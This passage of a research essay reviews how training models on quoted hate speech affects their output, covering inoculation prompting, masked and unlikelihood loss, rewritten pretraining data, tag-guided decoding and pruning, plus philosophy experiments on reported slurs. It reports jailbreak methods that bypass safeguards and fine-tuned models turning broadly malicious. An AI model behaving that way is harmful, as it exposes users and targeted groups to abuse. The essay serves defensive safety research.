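Korbak and colleagues had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to provoke toxic replies and refine them over ten rounds. The model trained with marks stayed up to ten times less toxic than the standard one, but its toxicity score kept rising from round to round with no clear plateau.

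### When the frame explains the words

If a frame already makes the harmful words likely, training on them may change the model less. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a training method on this idea. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When they put an instruction to speak Spanish before every training example and left it out at test time, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

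The method also worked when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. An ordinary fine-tuned model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. A model trained with the instruction on only the Spanish half never answered in Spanish and reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This fits the loss, because training pushes up the model's score for a token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. The push is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

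The best available argument that frames protect a model is that they can make harmful speech unsurprising. A sentence such as "the racist leapt onto the stage and shouted" leads the model to expect a racist slogan, so training on the slogan should do little to the model's speech elsewhere. The same slogan in a pamphlet that opens mildly would be more surprising and should affect the model's speech more widely. If so, blunt frames protect better than neutral ones. "A man said" gives little indication of what follows, and an opening quotation mark gives even less.

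One reason for caution is that an instruction helps only if the model has already learned what it implies. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, and prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. A model early in pretraining hasn't yet learned what racists shout, and it learns this partly from the quotations.

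The protection may also cover only what the frame describes. To keep models trained on insecure code from becoming broadly malicious, Tan and colleagues trained them with a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. The broad malice largely disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. By analogy, a frame that calls the speaker a bigot might keep a model from becoming bigoted, but the model might still repeat a false statistic from his speech.

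### Protection that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such protection holds when a prompt resembles the training data. Their experiment closest to quotation uses a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes and the assistant provides it. Earlier work had found that training on this dataset did not make a model broadly malicious, unlike training on insecure code supplied without a stated reason. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset and found significant malice when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

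Mention-only exposure looks safer in this result than in Enkhbayar's, since the innocent frame did protect the model on ordinary questions. The position of the frame might explain part of the difference. The educational reason was in the user's request, which the model was presumably never trained to write, so the model couldn't easily supply it. In Enkhbayar's data, the warnings were part of the text that the model learned to produce, as quotation is in a news article. However, the experiments also measured different things, malice on general questions in one and insecure code in the other.

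A model's harmful behavior can depend sharply on the prompt's format. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat, the model gave malicious answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Even in the latter mixture, the 10% that was harmless chat was apparently enough to teach the model how to respond to ordinary prompts. Pretraining data contains far more ordinary text than quoted hate, so the rate of hateful output on unframed prompts may also be low.

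But the model may learn a different condition from the one a person would infer. Dubiński and colleagues also applied inoculation to three datasets (insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona). Malice vanished on standard questions but returned with the inoculation prompt, with innocent prompts of a similar form, and even with prompts that meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written-out reasoning, generally reduced the problem without removing it.

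*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a modified version of inoculation on six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. In the set-ups that used harmful advice, the trait leaked most under prompts with the same structure as the training prompt. The modified method had lower average leakage than ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, so some leakage depends on training details that developers can change.

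These results make it hard to define an "ordinary prompt". A request to summarize a council meeting contains no quotation or villain, but it resembles a news report more than a recipe request does. If models learn the style of a frame as well as its meaning, they will be more likely to produce the slogan after the council meeting request than after the recipe one. A test made up mostly of recipe and maths questions would miss this and make the protection look stronger than it is.

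### How training strength affects leakage

Work on false facts separates conditioning from leakage most clearly. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would treat any statement placed in a special tag as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tag that stated the document's false fact. They left the tag out of the loss and compared three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

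When the prompt included the tag, belief in the false fact rose to the same level at all three rates within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate, but at both higher rates the model came to believe the fact. Testing only prompts with the tag would have shown no difference between the three models.

Sutradhar and Roger chose the lowest learning rate because it confined the belief to the tag. Their main training mixture also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's answers to preserve its normal behaviour. Nobody tunes the pretraining of a large model to keep quotations inside their frames. Heavy repetition of a slogan might well act like a higher learning rate, since it also moves the weights further, but Sutradhar and Roger didn't test this.

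A tag can also keep content out of unrelated answers without confining the knowledge itself. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B only on synthetic documents about a false fact. The model then brought the subject up where it didn't belong. For example, after training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might cite it when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. Because nearly every training document concerned the same fact, a bias toward mentioning it everywhere lowered the loss.

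The researchers reduced leakage into unrelated conversations by putting a short tag in front of every document, excluding the tag from the loss, and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages, 40,000 of each. The model still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did. The tag did little to stop leakage into relevant conversations, where the model still asserted the fact when asked about it directly without the tag.

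### Whether models discount a poor source

A reader of a history book discounts what a demagogue says because of who he is. If models did the same, quoted claims would affect them less than claims by trusted authors. *Believe It or Not* tested a related question, whether credible sources make false facts easier to learn, by rewriting its documents. One version attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to plausible invented ones, and a third named nobody. The model learned the false facts equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday wording lowered belief on some tests, though that rewrite also made the documents more generic.

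None of these versions attributed the claims to a *discredited* source, as a critical history does. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and gave a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights two kinds of document: questions and answers about "xyz", and definitions that said whom "xyz" stood for. Each definition started with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The "reliable" tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and the "unreliable" tag only on those that didn't.

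They then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, with no questions attached. When it answered questions about the new names, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned which source to trust and applied that to new text. The losses on the two kinds of definition were practically identical, so the model could predict both equally well even though it relied on them to different degrees. This is roughly what a developer would hope for from quotation, that a model could recite a demagogue's claims without adopting them.

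The effect was small, however, and appeared only in models with about a billion weights or more. It also shrank when the tags were less consistent, and quotation is not a consistent sign of falsehood, since newspapers quote scientists as well as demagogues. The model still absorbed some of the false definitions under the unreliable tag, because during the first stage it did slightly worse on questions about names with false definitions than on names with no definition. One unexplained result is that, on direct questions about whom a string stood for, the model did better with definitions under a brand-new tag than with those under the reliable tag.

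### From facts to speech

These experiments on tags and sources planted facts, and harmful speech may leak differently. Learning a fact is nearly the same as using it. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F will say so when someone asks about cakes. But a model that reads about a rally learns a fact *about* a slogan, that the crowd shouted it. It can use that fact to answer questions about the rally without any tendency to use the slogan itself. This is a reason to expect harmful speech to leak less than planted facts.

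Assistant training supports the same conclusion. Developers train assistants to decline hateful requests but give them no comparable training against stating a wrong oven temperature. Little in the model counteracts a leaked planted fact unless the fact contradicts something the model has learned well, and *Believe It or Not* found that planted beliefs with such contradictions were fragile.

On the other hand, the tone of training text can affect a model's replies more broadly than the facts in it do. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on odd but harmless tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the training made them give some malicious answers to unrelated questions. A thousand quoted speeches might make a model more contemptuous in general without teaching it to repeat any of them. A test that searched ordinary replies for particular slogans would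 miss this change.

*Believe It or Not* tested only factual beliefs and notes that its results may not cover normative beliefs (beliefs about what is right or should happen). Hateful speech mixes the two. "This group commits most of the crime" is a factual claim, and it could leak much as the false facts did if a model saw it often enough in quotations that left it uncorrected. "Drive them out" is a demand, and experiments on facts can't show whether demands would leak too. The false claim is probably more likely than the demand to turn up in an ordinary answer, because a user can ask an innocent question that the claim seems to answer.

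## Training methods meant to teach understanding without production

Putting harmful speech in quotation marks does not reliably stop a model from learning to produce it, because the training loss treats quoted words like any others. Developers can address this by tagging harmful words with warnings, excluding them from the loss, or replacing them. The argument that a prompt with a matching frame will elicit the words depends on four assumptions: training rewards predicting the words, training does not teach the model to avoid them, the prompt's author chooses the frame, and the words are the same in any frame. Each method undermines at least one of these assumptions.

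The table shows what each method would do to a short news report whose first sentence a classifier has flagged as harmful. [GROUP] stands for the people the slogan attacks.

| Method | What the model reads | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The speaker shouted, "[SLOGAN]". By midnight the crowd had smashed every [GROUP] shop in the street. | Every word |
| Tagging | The same words, with warning tags scattered among them | Every word and every tag |
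| Masked loss | The same words | The second sentence only |
| Unlikelihood loss | The same words | The second sentence, with a penalty for predicting the first |
| Rewriting | The speaker told a cruel lie about his neighbours, and people got hurt because others believed it. | Every word of the new version |
| Filtering | Nothing | Nothing |

### Hiding the words from the loss

Wang and colleagues call their selective loss SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier gives every token a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token would be risky for the model to generate and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

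$$L = -\sum_i \left[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\, f(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) + \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\, \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 when it doesn't, so only one of the two terms applies to each token. A low-risk token adds the usual $-\log p$, and a risky token adds an amount that depends on the choice of $f$.

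In the masked version, $f = 0$, so risky tokens add nothing to the loss but stay in the context. In the unlikelihood version, $f = \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token, so a risky token adds $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss. That is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, 0.22 when $p$ is 0.2, and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9. Training pushes the token's score down in proportion to $p$, whereas the ordinary loss pushes it up in proportion to $1-p$. The penalty therefore has little effect on a slogan unless the model already gives it a high probability.

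The model can still learn what the risky words mean because later words depend on them. In the news report, the masked loss doesn't train the model to write the slogan, but it does count [GROUP] in the next sentence. To predict which shops the crowd smashed, the model has to use the slogan. It predicts each word using the internal states it built for all the earlier words, including the flagged ones. Training adjusts how the model builds those states, but only in ways that help it predict low-risk words.

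Under the masked loss, a model learns nothing from a slogan at the very end of a document, because no later word depends on it. It learns little from a pamphlet, since most of the sentences are risky and few words are left to count toward the loss. It learns much more from a history book that quotes the pamphlet and then describes its effects. For selective loss, documents that mention harmful speech are therefore better training material than documents that use it.

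Masking can also lower the slogan's probability. In the worked case, the slogan followed 200 of 1,000 quotation frames, and the ordinary loss was lowest when the model gave it a probability of 20%. If a developer masks those 200 slogans, only the 800 harmless continuations count toward the loss. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is now lowest when the model gives all of the probability to the harmless continuations and none to the slogan. But if the slogan was a frame's only continuation in the training data, masking leaves no harmless continuation to train on, and the slogan's probability depends on what the model has learned from similar text. The same may happen when a user types the first half of the slogan and asks for the rest.

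The masked version stops rewarding the model for predicting the quoted words. The unlikelihood version does this too, and also trains the model not to produce them. Both depend entirely on the labels that mark which words are harmful. Unlike the goldfish loss, selective loss needs a classifier to find those words.

Wang and colleagues used a classifier that scores whole sentences for toxicity. It probably scores a quoted slur much like a sincere one, which is what a developer would want here. They suggest that later work could use classifiers that take more account of context. However, a classifier that did not flag quotations would put the quoted words back into the loss. Either kind might miss a slogan made of innocuous words, such as "Drive them out".

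### Toxic Reddit posts in the last stage of training

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had already filtered toxic text out of its training data. They took the second-to-last saved version of the model and reran the final 1,020 training steps, about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. These came to 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total. By the classifier's scores, only 34 million of those tokens were in definitely toxic sentences, while 81 million were in doubtful ones and 97 million in harmless ones.

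They compared five models:

| Model | Harmless sentences | Doubtful sentences | Definitely toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked | Ordinary loss | Hidden from the loss | Hidden from the loss |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalty |

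To measure production, they had each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a comment is toxic from the model's internal state after the comment. They trained the probe on 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

The model trained in the ordinary way on the Reddit documents was significantly more toxic than any of the others. The original OLMo was the least toxic but also the worst at recognizing toxicity. Adding only the harmless sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement must have come from the toxic ones. Both selective versions recognized toxic comments better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less toxic text. The advantage lasted through a short round of assistant training on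 150,000 examples.

The penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless text. On harmless Reddit posts that the models hadn't seen, the unlikelihood version had a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version (lower perplexity means better prediction). It had apparently learned to avoid some of Reddit's ordinary style along with the abuse. Penalizing the doubtful sentences as well slightly degraded the model, so Wang and colleagues penalized only the definitely toxic ones.

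A smaller experiment included between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents in a training run of 1 billion tokens. As the amount of toxic text increased, the masked model kept getting better at recognizing toxicity. Its output also became more toxic, though much less than with ordinary training. Hiding words from the loss therefore seems to slow the growth of toxic output without stopping it, perhaps because the classifier misses some of the abuse.

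These results measure something close to an unframed rate. The software always chose the most probable next token, so a slogan to which the model gives a probability of 20% may never appear in the output. Wang and colleagues did not test prompts with quoted or fictional frames, so their results don't show whether masking also lowers the framed rate. It ought to, since it hides the words in the same place where the frame introduces them. They left resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work, because testing it would require control over all of the pretraining data to keep toxic text from leaking in elsewhere.

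### People whom the model can describe but seldom names

In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to teach OLMo 1B facts about invented authors without teaching it to write the authors' names. They meant this as a small-scale stand-in for copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. They fine-tuned the model on short answers, such as a description of a novelist's upbringing, and labelled only the author's name as risky. They then asked the model questions that were not in the training data, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

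| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The selective versions were given the same questions but almost never repeated the names. They wrote "she" or "he", or left out the subject of the sentence. The masked version did this even though its training had no penalty for using names. Its loss still counted harmless alternatives, such as a pronoun at the start of a sentence, and these may have taken over the probability that would have gone to the name.

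Both selective versions lost some knowledge. Compared with the directly trained model, the masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers and the unlikelihood model about a fifth fewer. Differences this small between the two mean little, because each result varied by about two percentage points between runs. Wang and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's judgments against their own on only 15 answers.

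For harmful speech, the more serious limitation is in the questions. Each one named the author and asked for a fact, so the best answer never needed the name. A fictional or quoted frame could call for the name itself, for example by describing the author's life and books and breaking off at "Her name was", or by reproducing a title page that ends with "by". The 4.1% therefore shows only that the model avoids the hidden words when it can easily answer without them, not what it does when only those words would complete the prompt.

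### Rewriting the harmful text

Maini and colleagues changed the training text itself. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with two classifiers and kept the higher score. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite documents with scores from 1 to 3 in formats such as podcast scripts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and a child.

These instructions came from trial and error. An early prompt asked for a summary with a preamble about a challenging topic, and the results skipped important details. Another asked the model to open with a disclaimer and rephrase the text, but the results were wordy and still left things out. The best results came from asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud, in which every sentence had to be safe even out of context.

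Rewriting a harmful document differs from putting a warning on the original. Suppose a document begins with "The following is propaganda" and then prints [SLOGAN]. The loss still counts the slogan's tokens, and a user can delete the warning from the model's output. In a rewritten document, each sentence includes the explanation, so someone who copies a single line gets something like "The speaker told a cruel lie about his neighbours", which is useless as a slogan. Training doesn't reward the harmful words because the text no longer contains them. The model may still produce the same output in any frame, but that matters less when the words are harmless.

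The ideas survive the rewriting, though, as Maini and colleagues intended when they included an instruction in their teacher prompt not to eliminate any. The result resembles an indirect report, which also protects much better against a model repeating the original words than against it producing similar speech. Rewriting also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, since a historian who wants the speaker's exact words can't get them from a model trained only on the lesson about him.

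Maini and colleagues found that the rewritten text still contained some phrases associated with harm, though far fewer than the original web pages. They did not expect to remove them all, because a text that explains a sensitive subject has to name it. Their scoring instructions also have no separate rule for quotation or fiction. The scorer is supposed to consider context, but slurs and calls to violence still earn high scores, so whether a villain's dialogue in a novel is kept depends on how the scorer reads the page.

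Maini and colleagues treated documents with scores of 4 or 5 more harshly. They turned each one into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, and then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. The pretraining loss includes the user's turn as well as the assistant's, so the model learns to write the harmful request. It learns to do so for many kinds of speaker, because "User" was often replaced with a personal name or a job title. A prompt that ends with such a name or title could lead the model to produce a harmful request. The request is usually less dangerous than what it asks for, but it can itself contain an insult.

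### How much each change helped

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of these texts. They first tested the base models with prompts that began a harmful text for the model to complete. These prompts succeeded 44% of the time with standard pretraining and 11% of the time with safety pretraining. After the usual assistant training, which included examples of refusals, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference returned after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contained nothing harmful but weakened the models' tendency to refuse.

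| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus unsafe-content tags | about 8% |

Removing all the unsafe documents made the model slightly worse than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never saw unsafe text had no chance to learn how to respond to it. This gives some support to showing models harmful speech only as mentions, rather than deleting all of it.

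Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points from that level, and the refusals and moral lessons lowered it by another 13.6. More of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to decline than from changing harmful passages into safe ones. The shares might have differed if the researchers had made these changes in another order. None of the changes noticeably reduced the average score on general tests, which stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%.

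The tests behind the table used direct requests for harmful things, and the judge was told not to count text that merely discusses or reacts to harmful behaviour. A slogan that the model quoted and then rejected might therefore be judged safe. The percentages are good evidence about refusals but much weaker evidence about what the models would write inside a story.

### Tags that the model learns to predict

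The last step in that table keeps the harmful words. Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag at random positions in documents that the classifiers judged unsafe, and never in safe text. The number of tags was 5% of the text's length. Korbak and colleagues put their control tokens before each sentence, where a developer could use them to request good text. In Maini and colleagues' method, the model learns to predict the tags like any other token. If it learns well, it gives the tag a probability of about 0.05 at each position in unsafe text and nearly 0 in safe text, so the probability can be used to detect unsafe text at any point in a passage.

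SafeBeam, the decoding method that uses this alarm, is a variant of beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step the software does the following:

1. It extends every candidate with several probable next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, it computes how probable the tag would be as the next token.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
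4. From the rest, it keeps the most probable ones, as ordinary beam search would.

Suppose a prompt opens a quotation at a rally, and the model gives the slogan a probability of 20%. If the tag has a probability of 0.05 after the slogan's first words and 0.001 after "Friends and neighbours", SafeBeam drops the slogan even though it is a likely continuation. The user's choice of frame no longer determines the output, which weakens the premise that the prompt's author is in control. The premises about training stay true, because the loss still rewards every word of the slogan.

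The tag could be a less useful warning when the prompt is a page of hateful speech. The model may then assign the tag a similar probability after every candidate, leaving SafeBeam to choose between values such as 0.050 and 0.048. SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, so some continuation survives unless the model produces the tag itself. If it does, a company can stop the output and print a standard refusal. Anyone who downloads the model can avoid these safeguards by using ordinary sampling.

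The tags had to be present from pretraining. When Maini and colleagues used them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded after mathematics training, almost four times the rate when the tags were used from pretraining.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* uses a "quarantine" tag to tie bad behaviour to a special context, and recommends masking the tag from the loss so that the model sees it but never learns to write it. When the researchers removed this mask and changed nothing else, later training on risky advice left the model markedly less safe on prompts without the tag. They don't know why. One possibility is that a model that has learned to write the tag can put itself into the bad context, much as Enkhbayar's model wrote warnings that nobody had asked for. SafeBeam can't mask its tag in this way because its software reads the tag's probability, so the model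 has to learn to predict it. Quotation marks and reporting verbs are in the loss in ordinary training, so they resemble the unmasked quarantine tag.

### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model should be trained on rewritten and tagged text from the beginning. Many of them had worked on the earlier study, and they used the same kinds of data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on the fuller mixture from the start, two started with only safe documents and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth was trained only on safe documents.

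With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, switching at the very start worked best, presumably because it gave the model the most time to learn what the tag means. Against attacks that add machine-optimized strings of characters to a prompt, however, SafeBeam worked much better in models that had switched at 20% or 60%.

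Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe web text using the models' internal states. The probes worked best on models that had seen the tags from the start, but with ordinary sampling, those models did not produce the smallest amount of harmful text. Better recognition alone therefore did not mean less harmful text, at least for models of this size. Recognition helped most when software used it, as SafeBeam does.

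Delaying the tagged text doesn't remove the reward for harmful words. Training doesn't reward them while the model reads only safe documents, but it does once the tagged text is introduced. A late start also changes how much of that text the model sees, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not always produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

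They also found that leaving harmful subjects out may reduce general knowledge. The model that never switched answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the one that had the full mixture from the start. Maini and colleagues had found no such loss in their own comparison. Their model trained only on the safest documents scored 34.6%, and the one trained on the full set of rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons scored 33.3%. The effect on general knowledge is therefore uncertain.

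### Removing the ability after training

If understanding and production use different parts of a model, a developer could in principle train on everything and remove only production afterwards. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried this by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They first collected harmful answers from a model whose safeguards they had bypassed. For each weight $W$, they then estimated how much it contributed to those answers:

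$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answers. A negative score means that removing the weight would raise this loss, so the weight helps the model write such answers. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks.

These weights made up roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Changing them lowered the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a test that began each answer for the model. Changing weights that the researchers found with requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence, which suggests that these kinds of output depend partly on the same weights.

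Removing some of the weights that a model uses to produce harmful text undermines the premise that the model keeps the probabilities it learned in training. The training data may have rewarded a slogan in many frames, but no frame in a prompt can restore the missing weights.

Some of the attacks that Orgad and colleagues tested are closer to fictional or quoted framing than anything in the studies of SLUNG or rewriting, though none used quotations or novels. One attack combined translated requests with an instruction to play a role, and pruning cut the harmfulness scores of three models from between 0.15 and 0.34 to 0.002 or less. Another attack showed the model a long invented transcript in which an assistant had already answered many harmful questions. Pruning almost eliminated the harm from this attack in two Qwen models, but in Llama the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24, so a pruned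 model can apparently still give harmful answers after such a transcript even if it rarely does when told to play a role.

The reduction was also weaker when the researchers both disabled refusals and wrote the start of each answer. On requests they had not used to choose which weights to prune, Llama's score fell from about 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46.

The abilities that remained after pruning are the more interesting result for training on mentions. Llama still identified practically all harmful requests as harmful, and a judge gave its explanations of the harm 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 5.0 to 3.9. But Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen refused 91% of simple yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers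 got the explanations only by supplying their first few words. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance. Such a model would probably need further work before a company could use it to moderate comments.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also separates recognizing harm from producing it. It traces the recognition of harm in a prompt to a model's early layers, or stages of computation, and the response to later ones. A few neurons in the final layer act as a gate between compliance and refusal. Orgad and colleagues instead removed refusal by pruning five to seven consecutive layers near the middle of a model, but found no similarly narrow range that controlled harmful output. Both studies find that recognition and production can be separated, but they would lead a developer to change different parts of the model.

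The separation seems to come largely from assistant training. When Orgad and colleagues let pruning lower a model's trivia test score by at most 5 percentage points, it reduced harmful output by 92% in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the base version. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, with refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmful output much less after supervised fine-tuning than after the later preference training. The Qwen base models were an exception, but they already refused some requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. A base model trained on harmful speech only in quotations probably doesn't store the ability to write it in a few separate weights that pruning could remove.

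Pruning is also reversible. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, although some recovered answers had the form of a harmful text without its substance. For example, one pruned and retrained model was asked for a poem praising a genocide and wrote one condemning it. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight into how models work, not as a deployable defence.

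## Whether harmful words inside a quotation or story still do harm

The training methods above treat a hateful line as something to prevent even when a character says it. A novelist could object that authors, historians and reporters mention hateful words every day without doing anything wrong, and that a model does the same if it writes such words only for villains and quoted demagogues. If the objection is sound, a high rate of hateful text inside stories and quotations isn't a failure, and mention-only exposure works well as long as the rate outside them stays low.

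How much a quotation or story reduces the harm of the words inside it depends on the content. The framing makes a slur somewhat less hurtful, but it does little to weaken well-written propaganda and nothing to weaken working instructions.

### Slurs in quotation marks

In 2013 the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued that slurs offend because they are taboo words, so anyone who utters one breaks the taboo, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Tenchini (2021), in *Words in Motion*, sets out what this implies for reports. If someone says "Ann said that Paul is a [SLUR]", the offence comes from the speaker, not Ann. Even a sentence that only explains what the slur means would offend.

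Most other theories locate the offence in what a slur conveys. Stojnic and Lepore (2026) list several, including the proposal that people who use a slur take it for granted that the group's members are despicable. On such theories, quoting a slur or giving it to a fictional character might prevent the offence. The philosopher Christopher Hom holds that the contempt is part of the slur's literal meaning, so in the report about Paul only Ann has expressed any. Carrus and Panzeri (2016) explain in *Slurs and Negation* that he attributes the discomfort listeners still feel to squeamishness. Someone defending the model could likewise attribute readers' discomfort with its villains' words to squeamishness. But Jeshion (2026) describes a view that Lepore and Matthew Stone put forward in 2014, on which the sting comes from associations that the word triggers in anyone who sees or hears it, even in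 quotation marks.

These theories predict different reactions to reported slurs, which Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019) tested in three studies in *How bad is it to report a slur?* *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018), a conference abstract on the same work, describes the method. Participants rated offensiveness online, in Italian, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the pilot, they rated slurs, ordinary insults and neutral words on their own. In the next study, they rated sentences of the form "X is a P", where P was one of those words. The last study compared someone saying such a sentence with someone else reporting it, as in "Y said that X is a P".

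Three studies by Cepollaro and colleagues found that reporting a slur makes it less offensive, but still offensive. Slurs were more offensive than insults in isolation. Unexpectedly, this reversed in sentences of the form "X is a P", where P is the slur or insult. They suggest this is because, unlike an insult, a slur also gives information about the person.

In a similar test, Carrus and Panzeri asked 132 Italian undergraduates to rate eight slurs, also from 1 to 7. The slurs averaged 4.61 on their own, and their neutral equivalents 1.73. A person who reported somebody else's slur averaged 3.83, compared with 4.49 for a person who used one in a question. Reporting therefore removed about a quarter of the 2.9-point difference between a slur and a neutral word. This comparison is imperfect, because the students rated the word when it appeared alone and the speaker when it was reported. The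 average may also hide large differences, because the eight words range from severe racial slurs to a rude name for Germans.

In *Slurs in quarantine*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2023) compared a plain statement with a direct quotation, an indirect report and a mixed quotation that put only the slur in quotation marks. All three kinds of report were less offensive than the plain statement, but still offensive. For slurs, though not for insults, the indirect report was more offensive than the direct quotation. Cepollaro and colleagues suggest that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur.

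In training data, an indirect report is safer than a direct quotation because it usually drops the original wording. But an indirect report that keeps a slur is more harmful than a direct quotation, because it repeats the slur without the quotation marks that would mark it as someone else's word.

The ratings fit poorly with both the claim that a reported slur always keeps its full offence and the claim that reporting removes it. The objection is therefore partly right about slurs. A villain's slur is probably less offensive than the same slur in the assistant's own voice, but it may still hurt a reader who belongs to the group it targets, and the average ratings can't show how much.

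A reporter can also often avoid the word. Tenchini mentions euphemisms such as "the N-word", and a model can write those too. Lepore's *Inflammatory Language* uses "mudblood", an insult for some wizards in the Harry Potter novels, in place of real slurs in its examples. A substitute is enough for a lecture on how slurs work, but the Italian experiments had to show people the actual words to measure how offensive they were.

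### A speech without its story

Bigots already know slurs, so a model that prints one gives them nothing new, but a propaganda speech takes some skill and time to write. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a demagogue addresses a crowd, and the model writes it. The user can then post the speech under his own name without changing a word. He is now using the words himself, and his readers don't see the story they came from.

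When someone takes a harmful speech out of a story and uses it, a model that wrote the speech may be more responsible than a novelist would be. Readers don't usually blame a novelist when an extremist borrows a villain's speech. The novelist wrote for readers of the novel, who also see the consequences of what the villain says, and the extremist has to use the speech the novelist wrote. A model writes for the person who made the request. It can mention last week's news and a particular town, and write another version if the first isn't persuasive enough. That person may be the one who removes the story, and some people ask for the story only because the model refuses to write the speech without it.

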